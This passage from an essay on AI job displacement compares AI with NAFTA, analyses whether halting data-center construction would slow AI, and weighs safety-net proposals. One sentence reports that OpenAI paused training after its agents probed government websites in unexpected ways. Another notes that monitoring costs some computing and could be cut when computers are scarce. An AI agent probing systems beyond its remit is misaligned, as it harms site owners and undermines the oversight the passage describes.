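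This method measures gaps between counties and can't show how many jobs the country lost in all. If an unexposed county grew faster, the gap would widen even if no one in the exposed county was laid off. Jiwon Choi told the American Economic Association that the study does not show whether NAFTA was good for the economy as a whole.

#### The South and the Rust Belt

The most exposed counties were mainly in the South, where textiles, clothing and shoes were big employers. Fain's Rust Belt, in the Midwest, had been losing factories for years before 1994. But a score based on tariffs probably misses much of what happened to autoworkers. Scott argues that companies moved production to Mexico largely because NAFTA made their investments there safer and cheaper. An assembly plant could leave Michigan for that reason even if the American tariff on cars had been low all along.

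Scott counted 108,000 displaced jobs in vehicles and parts, and Michigan was the state hit hardest for its size, with losses equal to 1% of its employment. According to the backgrounder, the American auto industry has lost about 350,000 jobs since 1994, about a third of its workforce, while Mexico's grew from 120,000 workers to 550,000. NAFTA did not cause all of that, but Fain leads the union whose industry went through it, so it's easy to see why he makes the comparison.

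He is also right about the anger. The counties most exposed to NAFTA had been solidly Democratic before a Democratic president championed the agreement. In House elections, they moved about 4.4 percentage points toward the Republicans relative to the least exposed counties.

### The retraining that workers were promised

Congress did keep the promise of retraining on paper. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program dating from the 1960s, served people who lost their jobs because of trade. It offered them income support, training, and help with job searches and moving. The law that enacted NAFTA added a version for workers affected by trade with Canada and Mexico, as well as a fund for their communities.

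Very few people used TAA. Choi and colleagues found that the growth in applications covered only about 5% of the jobs lost in exposed counties, and officials approved roughly half of those applications. More people turned to federal disability insurance, but the new awards equaled less than a tenth of the lost jobs.

The rules explain part of this. At least three workers had to file a petition together within a year of losing their jobs and show that trade was to blame. If officials agreed, each worker then had to apply separately. The woman in the diner had no realistic claim because diners don't compete with imports.

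Researchers disagree about how much TAA helped the people it did reach. In 2012, the research firm Mathematica evaluated the program for the Department of Labor by comparing participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. Participants earned less at first, as expected while they were in training, but in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The follow-up years included the recession of 2008 and 2009, when it was hard to start a new career.

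Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study is more favorable and has a better design. People who join a program may have worse prospects than those who don't, in ways that researchers can't see. Hyman avoided this problem by using the fact that some government investigators approved more petitions than others. Groups of workers got their investigator largely by chance, so those with lenient investigators should have been otherwise similar to those with strict ones. He found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, though Choi and colleagues note that the benefit seemed to fade within that time.

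If Hyman is right, TAA gave workers a decent start but not a lasting new career, and its worst failure was that it reached almost no one. Wilson (2002), in *NAFTA*, a report for Congress, had already cited case studies of affected communities where the assistance did not meet workers' needs. The program's authority to take in new groups of workers expired on 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, because Congress had not renewed it. Even if Congress had renewed it, TAA would not have helped a bookkeeper replaced by software, because it covered only jobs lost to trade.

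Fain's line about retraining is therefore the best-supported part of his speech.

### Where the comparison holds

A low national unemployment rate is weak evidence about whether a particular group of workers is in trouble. The rate averaged 4.0% in 2000, when employment in the counties most exposed to NAFTA was already about 6% behind. It was also 4.0% in November 2026, and people who doubt that AI is hurting workers often point to it.

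The job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 were more than three times Scott's estimate of the jobs NAFTA displaced in an average year, though the first figure comes from announcements and the second from a model. If a loss as modest as 40,000 jobs a year could do lasting damage to towns and to a political party's hold on them, AI could do the same even if job losses fall far short of the largest forecasts.

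The experts of 1993 also underestimated how quickly tariffs would fall. They argued in their letter that the cuts would be too gradual to eliminate many jobs, but most came within two years. Economists who expect employers to adopt AI slowly could make a similar mistake, because buying software licenses takes less time than moving a factory to Mexico.

Comparing the gains from NAFTA and AI helps Fain's case in a way he didn't mention. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that NAFTA added "no more than a few billion dollars" a year to GDP. At $3 billion, that is about $10 per American. Divided among Scott's 682,900 displaced jobs, it would be about $4,400 per job, far less than a year's wages. If AI raised national income by only 0.5%, the gain would be around $170 billion a year. The country could then afford to compensate many more people than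 NAFTA displaced, so leaving them with nothing would be much harder to excuse.

But AI's gains may go to fewer people. Cheaper imports benefited almost everyone who bought clothes or a car. People will benefit from AI as customers too, but a large share of the profits could go to a few companies and their shareholders.

### Where it breaks down

In 1993 NAFTA's supporters told workers that the jobs would stay, whereas AI executives Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman have told them that a great many jobs will go. Fain partly acknowledges this difference when he accuses the industry of presenting the killing of millions of jobs as a good thing. The White House's talk of new jobs in an AI economy is closer to what workers heard in the 1990s. The lesson about broken promises therefore applies much better to the administration than to Amodei, who may be overestimating job losses.

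The workers are also different. NAFTA mostly hurt low-wage factory workers without degrees, and barely affected college graduates. So far the clearest signs of trouble from AI are among young people, many with degrees, who are looking for their first jobs in fields such as software. They may find it easier to move than a 50-year-old textile worker with a house in a mill town. Office work is also less concentrated in particular towns than textiles were, though a town that depends on one insurer's claims department could decline as mill towns did.

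A program like TAA would also not cover young people who never get hired, because they have no layoff to petition about and no former coworkers to sign with them.

Another difference is that NAFTA was a single change with a published timetable. A tariff can fall to zero only once, and companies and workers knew years ahead which ones would go. McLaren and Hakobyan found that wages for less-educated workers rose in places where tariffs were due to fall later. Their explanation is that some workers left early, which made those who stayed scarcer, but this is hard to square with Choi and colleagues' finding that people mostly stayed put. Nobody can publish a timetable for AI, and the models keep improving, so workers can't know when the shock will come or when it will be over.

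The lack of a clear date also makes the damage from AI harder to prove. The release of ChatGPT is the nearest equivalent to January 1994, when NAFTA took effect, but the employment figures show no such clean break at that point.

For Sanders's demand, the most important difference between NAFTA and AI is that NAFTA depended on a law, which Congress voted on in November 1993 and could have rejected. Rejecting it would have kept the tariffs, although trade with Mexico was already growing and would have continued. Congress never voted to begin the AI boom, so it has no comparable law to reject or repeal. A moratorium would have to restrain something that companies are already doing.

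Even with NAFTA, changing the law later did not undo the damage. The United States replaced it with the USMCA in 2020, and the trade deficit with Mexico and Canada then grew from $125 billion that year to a projected $263 billion in 2025, according to Hersh (2025), in *Did Trump really fix NAFTA?*. The UAW wants the agreement rewritten again, and its *Trade and the American Dream* (2026) calls for a rule that companies must "build here to sell here". Canceling NAFTA without a replacement would have hurt other workers, because factories on both sides of the border had come to depend on each other's parts. Auer, Bonadio and Levchenko, in *The Economics and Politics of Revoking NAFTA*, estimated that revoking it would make Americans about 0.2% worse off overall, and that workers in some industries would lose up to 2.7% while others would gain up to 2.3%.

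This favors acting before an industry has reorganized itself around AI, as Sanders wants to do. But it doesn't show that putting protections into law first is enough. Congress wrote NAFTA's adjustment programs into the same act as the agreement, and they still reached only a few of the people who needed them. If Congress met the bill's loosely worded condition on displacement with another program of that size, most displaced workers would be no better off than the textile workers were.

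## Whether halting data centers would slow AI

Sanders's bill would halt data center construction to prevent job losses in offices, hospitals and warehouses. A halt would protect those jobs only if it left AI companies short of computers and the shortage kept AI too weak or too expensive for employers to replace workers with it. A national halt would almost certainly reduce the number of new computers, but it is much less certain that this would save many jobs.

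### From building sites to computers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, measured by raw calculating speed. The capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also counts memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Demand for chips still exceeds supply.

New chips need buildings with enough power and cooling. Sanders's bill would stop construction already under way, so new data centers would stop opening within months. A halt on new permits alone would take much longer to have an effect, because sites that already had permits would keep opening.

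Even under the bill, computing capacity might keep growing for a while if regulators let owners swap old chips for faster ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs. By Epoch AI's estimate, they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. An owner who replaced H100s one for one with chips as powerful as these TPUs would have 2.5 times the computing power without any new construction. Such upgrades could not continue indefinitely, because newer chips often need more electricity and cooling than an old building can supply.

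### From computers to stronger models

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls more computing "the key to AI progress", though it counts better algorithms and data as crucial too. AI companies' spending suggests they agree. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A halt would slow the arrival of stronger models because AI companies would have to divide a fixed supply of computers between training new models and serving customers. Suppose a company uses 40% of its computers for training and 60% for customers. To double its training computers, it would have to cut the customers' share to 20% and give up about two-thirds of the revenue that pays for the training. It could train for twice as long instead, but then the new model would come out later.

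Under a halt, safety work would have to compete with training for the same computers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to Liu's Chinese-language report *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). A company short of computers would be tempted to cut back on monitoring, so a halt without safety rules could make the remaining training riskier.

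### From computers to cheaper models

The best reason to expect little from a halt is that AI needs less money, and probably much less computing, each year to do the same task. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

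The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Suppose an insurer rents enough computers for AI to process 10,000 claims a day, and a national halt then prevents it from renting any more for a year. The table shows how many claims a day it could process at the end of that year if the computing needed for each claim fell as fast as Roodman and Bye's prices. The second row assumes no halt and that the insurer's capacity grew as fast as the capacity to run agents did.

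| Claims a day after one year | Cost falls 13-fold | Cost falls 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays fixed | 130,000 | 47,000 |
| Capacity grows 4.6-fold | 598,000 | 216,000 |

With no new computers, the insurer could still automate many more claims than before, which is bad for its claims processors. But it could automate only about a fifth as many as it could have without the halt. If building then resumed at its old pace, the insurer would reach the figure in the second row after another four and a half to six months. On these figures, a one-year halt delays automation by about half a year or a little less.

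The example overstates what fixed capacity can do, for several reasons:

- Part of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, which the insurer wouldn't have.
- Prices can fall while the computing needed stays the same. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on their article, added that AI companies make large losses, so investors are paying part of the bill.
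- Cheaper models come out of research, and the research needs computers as well.
- A claim is harder to finish than an exam question. Another reader pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly.

Other estimates of the fall in cost vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that found a 24.5-fold fall per year on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.23-fold fall on another. If the 13-fold figure is too high, a halt would achieve more. At the 3.23-fold rate, the insurer's delay would be nearly seven months, and if the computing needed for a claim didn't fall at all, the delay would be the full year.

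### From models to jobs

A shortage of computers doesn't seem to be limiting job displacement now. The models are already on sale, but the Federal Reserve economists found that most firms use AI little or not at all. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million, based on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The Stanford payroll study implies fewer than 2 million missing jobs nationwide, even if AI caused the entire gap. One company may therefore have had enough computers to do several times as much work as AI has so far taken from people.

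Those digital workers aren't yet equivalent to human workers. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two ranked highest on its index, on real tasks from its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Employers also have to reorganize their work, and halting data center construction would hardly affect how long that takes.

A shortage would raise the price of AI, but perhaps not by enough to stop employers from replacing workers with it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do a task for $1 to $10 that costs much more when a person does it. If the person costs $200 and a halt triples the price of the AI from $10 to $30, the employer still saves $170. Rationing could protect more jobs than higher prices would, because a firm that can't get any computing time can't automate.

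A halt could matter much more if AI improves enough to replace workers on a large scale. Epoch AI noted that seven million digital workers is a small number compared with the world's workforce. To displace tens of millions of people, companies would need many more computers or much cheaper models, and they may soon have both. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. In another article that month, Epoch AI found that the construction boom could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be any work for them.

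The workers who would gain most from a halt are therefore those whose jobs AI can't do yet. A halt would do little for a graduate who can't find a first programming job, because the software that does junior programmers' work is already running. Truck drivers would benefit only indirectly, because driverless trucks carry their own computers. A halt might slow the training of better driving software, but it wouldn't keep finished trucks off the road.

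### New York's halt

New York was the first state to halt large data centers. There are two measures, and only one, an executive order, was in force at the beginning of December. Axios wrote that the state had "passed" a one-year moratorium, while MultiState described an executive order.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. The bill would stop state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk 2026, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*). It also includes labor protections and separate electricity and water rates for data centers, according to its sponsor's announcement (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). As of 2 December, the bill had not yet reached the governor for her signature (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the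 State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

Governor Kathy Hochul had acted without it. Her Executive Order No. 62, signed on 14 July, is narrower than the bill (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). It requires the state's environmental agency to hold back permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Applications the agency had already accepted as complete are exempt, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. The pause ends when another agency finishes a study of data centers' effects on the environment, the electricity grid and local communities.

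Even the length of the halt is uncertain. In a press release, the governor promised a moratorium of up to one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) noted that the order sets no deadline for the study, so the halt could last longer if the study is late.

The order has probably done very little to slow AI so far, because New York has almost no data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). It does affect future plans, since developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid as of May (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*). But smaller projects can go ahead. In Orangetown, DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a site that would remain below 50 megawatts, so the order doesn't apply to it. The local planning board has done more to slow that project. After months of public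 protest, the board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, the Rockland County Business Journal reported.

### Texas's pause on grid connections

Texas matters more to the industry. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted data centers for years, ordered state regulators and the grid operator to audit every data center project waiting for a grid connection. No project could move forward until they finished the audit, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

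The grid operator was considering more than 474 gigawatts of connection requests, about 90% of them for data centers (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). That is roughly 35 times the data center requests in New York. Developers will probably never build most of it, because requesting a connection costs far less than building a site. The order still had an immediate effect, as the grid operator suspended notices it had planned to send on 7 August about how it had classified the projects, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

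The audit Abbott imposed covers tax breaks, water, ownership and how much power each site will generate for itself, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. He didn't impose it to slow AI or protect jobs, and data centers already operating are unaffected. A project that fails would lose its grid connection, which would be less of a threat to a site with its own gas turbines. Projects that pass can go ahead, so the pause may delay building without reducing it much.

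### Local refusals and the November ballot

Towns have stopped individual projects. Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025 after residents argued against a billion-dollar data center, and the developer later withdrew. According to a count by the news site Heatmap, cited in Understanding AI, developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition. About 40% of the projects that met opposition were canceled.

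The canceled projects represented more than $50 billion in spending. According to Furman's figures, Americans now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, so the cancellations would equal about 6% of one year's spending even if none of that money went to another site.

After a developer withdrew a data center project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north in Stokes County. A reader who commented on Understanding AI's article doubted that the second project was a replacement, putting the first site at 120 acres and the second at 1,800. If it was, the residents of Matthews kept the data center out of their town without slowing AI.

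Finding another site became harder on 3 November 2026, when voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, by Giella's count. Each measure applies only in the place that voted for it, so a developer can still try the next county, though that county may be planning its own restrictions. Candidates from both parties had already called for statewide pauses, including, according to Axios, Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican running in Pennsylvania.

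Local opponents also tend to focus on the data centers themselves. Factories that make servers and electrical gear for them have met almost no resistance, according to a Wired report that Understanding AI cites. The equipment will therefore be ready for any place that agrees to host a data center.

### Building abroad

A national moratorium would keep developers from moving a project to the next county, but they could still build in other countries. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, 20 times the threshold in New York's order. An insurer in Chicago could have its claims processed there almost as easily as in Ohio. If Congress halted construction and did nothing else, much of the building might move abroad, along with the construction jobs.

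Sanders's export ban is meant to prevent this, and it would probably work fairly well for a few years. Few countries could build large AI data centers without American chips. China is the most likely exception. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But the ban wouldn't prevent American companies from renting computers that were already abroad when it began. Without the ban, the moratorium would lose a good part of its effect.

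### Slowdowns by the companies themselves

In 2026 two AI companies slowed training without a halt in data center construction. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI had also moved resources to safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

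Sam Altman said OpenAI's pause would affect later releases but not the next one, Astra. Outsiders couldn't easily judge how much the company had given up. Liu quotes people online who suspected that a company could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly. The suspicion is hard to disprove, but the hacking of Hugging Face in July had given OpenAI a good reason to stop. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training again within three months, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways.

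No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the time will go mainly to improving security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

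The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects much less from it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Each week of delay would then postpone them by less than half a day. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so pretraining will start in January with better ones.

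A long halt in construction should cause more delay for its length than Anthropic's decision did, so the same ratio does not apply. The halt would limit computing for every purpose, including research, whereas the computers Anthropic would have used for pretraining are presumably free for other work during its delay. A halt would also affect all American companies at once, while Anthropic's rivals could keep going.

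Lifland's group also modeled a different kind of slowdown, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
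|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on one group's model of a process nobody has observed. They also describe what AI will be able to do, and employers would take longer to act on it. If they are roughly right, though, a rule about how companies use their models could delay the automation of office work by several months without stopping any construction.

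The critics of these slowdowns want far longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. He also favors limits on how much computing companies may use for AI research. Like Sanders's moratorium, these limits would target computing, but electricians could keep working and companies could keep serving customers.

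## What an adequate safety net would be

Sanders's bill would halt data center construction until Congress had protected workers from displacement, but none of the speakers in April said how much protection would be enough. Members of Congress have since proposed several specific measures. Many center on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), although retraining reached very few of the workers NAFTA displaced. Others would shorten the working week, tax AI, take shares in AI companies or pay people who lose their jobs.

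To compare them, suppose an insurance claims processor earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and gets health coverage through her employer. Software is about to take over most of her work.

### A 32-hour week

On 8 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, announced the return of their Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. The act would lower the point at which employers owe overtime from 40 hours a week to 32, in steps over four years, though longer weeks would remain legal (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12, and they couldn't cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

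Unions agree on this bill more than they do on the moratorium. *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sanders' Senate office, lists the AFL-CIO, the nurses, the flight attendants and the UAW, where Fain was already campaigning for a 32-hour week, among the bill's endorsers. These are four of the six labor organizations that stood with Sanders in April. The other two, both teachers' unions, aren't on the list.

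Employers would bear the cost. If the claims processor earns the same $1,000 for 32 hours, her hourly pay rises 25%, from $25 to $31.25. Suppose she handles 100 claims in a 40-hour week. To keep the labor cost of each claim at $10, she has to handle all 100 in 32 hours, which means 25% more output per hour.

| Her week | Weekly pay | Claims handled | Labor cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, as now | $1,000 | 100 | $10.00 |
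| 32 hours, same speed | $1,000 | 80 | $12.50 |
| 32 hours, 25% faster | $1,000 | 100 | $10.00 |
| 40 hours, overtime based on $25 an hour | $1,100 | 100 | $11.00 |
| 40 hours, overtime based on $31.25 an hour | $1,375 | 100 | $13.75 |

The last two rows differ because the ban on pay cuts may or may not require the employer to raise her hourly rate before calculating overtime. If it doesn't, and she can't work any faster, her employer would do better to keep her on 40 hours, and she would get a 10% raise but no extra time off. The Office of Representative Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026) treats either result as a success, since workers would get "more of their time back" or more overtime pay.

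If output per hour grows 2% a year, it takes about 11 years to rise 25%. To rise that much in the bill's four years, it would have to grow 5.7% a year, and none of the gain would be left for raises. Sanders and Takano reply that workers have already earned the shorter week, because productivity has risen 93.2% since 1979 and wages only 33.7%. That is a reasonable complaint about who got the gains of the past 47 years, but it isn't evidence that this insurer can pay 25% more per hour now. The sociologist Juliet Schor, who favors a four-day week, estimated that AI could let 35 million American workers move to 32 hours within a decade. Sataua puts that at 28% of the workforce.

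Trials of shorter weeks have gone well, but under easier conditions than the bill would create. In Britain in 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months without cutting pay, and 56 of them kept the arrangement afterwards. Among the companies that supplied figures, revenue rose slightly. A 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour by Wen Fan, Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries and compared them with staff at 12 companies that hadn't changed their hours. Burnout fell and health improved. But the companies had volunteered, many did office work in which meetings were easy to cut, and average hours fell by only about five a week.

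Under Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week, a hospital with 100 nurses working 40 hours each would need 125 to staff the same wards, because it can't make up the lost nursing hours by cutting meetings. That would create 25 jobs, which the hospital would have to pay for. The bill also covers only employees with a legal right to overtime, which leaves out most lawyers and teachers.

The shorter week would share the gains among people who still have jobs. It would not help the claims processor after a layoff, and by making labor more expensive, it would give her employer another reason to automate. Congress would therefore need something else for people without jobs.

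### A tax on AI

Bill Gates has argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An employer who pays a clerk $50,000 also owes $3,825 in payroll tax, but owes none on software. In the worst case, worker displacement could cut developed countries' tax revenue by 15%, according to a Windfall Trust report cited in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

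The most developed plan is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar and two other House Democrats introduced on 7 August. Large AI companies would pay a tax on the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes) or on their AI revenue, whichever tax was higher. The rates would be 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A company that ran a free, downloadable model to cut its own labor costs would also pay.

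The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Randi Weingarten joined the press call announcing the bill, which the AFT supports, according to the Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar's office also expects the tax to save jobs by offsetting automation's current advantage.

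At its starting rates, the tax would hardly discourage employers from replacing workers with AI. If AI can do a $50,000 clerk's job for $5,000 a year, a 3% tax adds $150. Nor would the tax pay for many public jobs. A million jobs at $60,000 each would cost $60 billion a year, and a 3% tax would raise that much only if AI revenue reached $2 trillion. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, accepts that it would raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. The tax's effect therefore depends mainly on how steeply the rate rises once unemployment passes 5%.

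Many economists would rather tax profits than tokens. A tax on tokens makes AI more expensive both for a doctor who uses it to check a diagnosis and for an insurer that uses it to replace staff. A tax on profits lets companies use AI wherever it helps and then takes a share of the gains, including those of banks and retailers that buy AI rather than develop it. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar answered that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI itself brings in more as unemployment grows.

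That depends on the price of AI, which has been falling about 13-fold a year for a given level of performance. If the insurer's AI bill drops from $5,000 to $500, the tax drops with it, but the clerk is still out of work. Total revenue could still rise if companies used far more AI, but Congress shouldn't count on the tax keeping pace with job losses.

Other senators have proposed their own versions. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion of public money, which it would later repay, and that Kelly's office gave no estimate of what the taxes would raise. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes praise for the fund from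 Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would put an excise tax on data center operators and end several of their tax breaks. Unlike the moratorium, Wyden's tax would let the construction boom continue and raise money from it for workers.

Some people in the industry accept the principle. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models and admitted that this was against his own interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on the tokens it uses.

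### A public share of the companies

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's shares and put them in a public fund. It would apply to companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, according to a summary of the bill. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list that Congress supplies, would vote the public's shares.

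The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and says that an annual payout of 5% could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. For the claims processor, this is about one week's pay. If the $350 billion went only to people who had lost their jobs, each would get about $36,000 after one year of losses, which the Senate staff put at 9.7 million jobs. By the tenth year of losses at that rate, each would get about $3,600.

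It's unclear where the $350 billion would come from. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the fund couldn't sell its shares, and many of the companies pay little or nothing in dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't profitable when Sanders presented the bill. When reporters asked about this on a call, Sanders said, "We will see what happens," and added that the public couldn't lose money on stock it hadn't bought (Munis, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests that the holdings could support government borrowing. That would raise cash, but taxpayers would owe the debt if the shares collapsed.

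Shareholders would pay for the fund, and Axios noted that they include workers' retirement accounts and public pension funds. LPE Project answers that most of the cost would fall on the people best able to bear it. Both are right. Rich households own most American stock, but a retired teacher's pension fund would still lose half its stake in each company.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* objects that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hurt the companies' profits. Sanders expects the commissioners to use their votes for the opposite purpose. Public ownership would conflict most with his own moratorium. If a halt cut the companies' value by a third, everyone's payment would fall from about $1,030 to under $700, so voters who depended on it would have a reason to oppose the halt.

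Giving the public a stake in AI has support well beyond the left. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Munis reports that Sam Altman told Sanders he agreed with public equity but couldn't support a 50% stake. President Trump has also floated government stakes in AI companies, and Bessent would use them to fund Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. The center-right American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* rejects the approach, arguing that putting the government in the boardroom would create bad incentives.

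Alaska has the longest American record with such a fund. It has paid residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and the payment was $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A dividend of this size doesn't seem to stop people working, but it is also too small to live on.

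### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Unemployment insurance would already help the claims processor, but each state sets its own terms. Suppose hers pays at most $400 a week for 16 weeks, or $6,400 in total. Wyden's draft U.S. Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would make every state pay for at least 26 weeks and replace 75% of earnings, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. If that average were $1,200 a week, the maximum would be at least $800, so she would get the full 75%, or $750 a week. Over 26 weeks she would get $19,500, and paying that to a million people like her would cost $19.5 billion. Kelly's bill also sets 75% for 26 weeks.

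Under a bill described by Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That trigger makes sense for a recession, but the rate was 4.0% in November, and displacement in a few occupations could go on for years without raising it to 8.5%.

Two other parts of the bill fit displacement better. "Transition Wages" would give people displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Limiting the support to them may bring back a problem from the NAFTA years, when workers had to prove that trade had cost them their jobs. The cause could be hard to prove if, for example, an insurer cut staff after both losing customers and buying software. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by calling for a stronger safety net for people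 who lose a job "for any reason".

The other is a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the insurance system, including gig workers. Under the 2023 version of Wyden's plan, it would have paid $250 a week and covered people entering the workforce for the first time (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). If the new bill does the same, it would reach the graduates employers aren't hiring.

Wyden's bill had little chance in a Republican Senate. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Wyden will have to reintroduce it and Trump could veto it. Even a generous version has limits. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would call for other policies as well, since unemployment insurance is meant to carry people from one job to the next.

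#### Wage insurance

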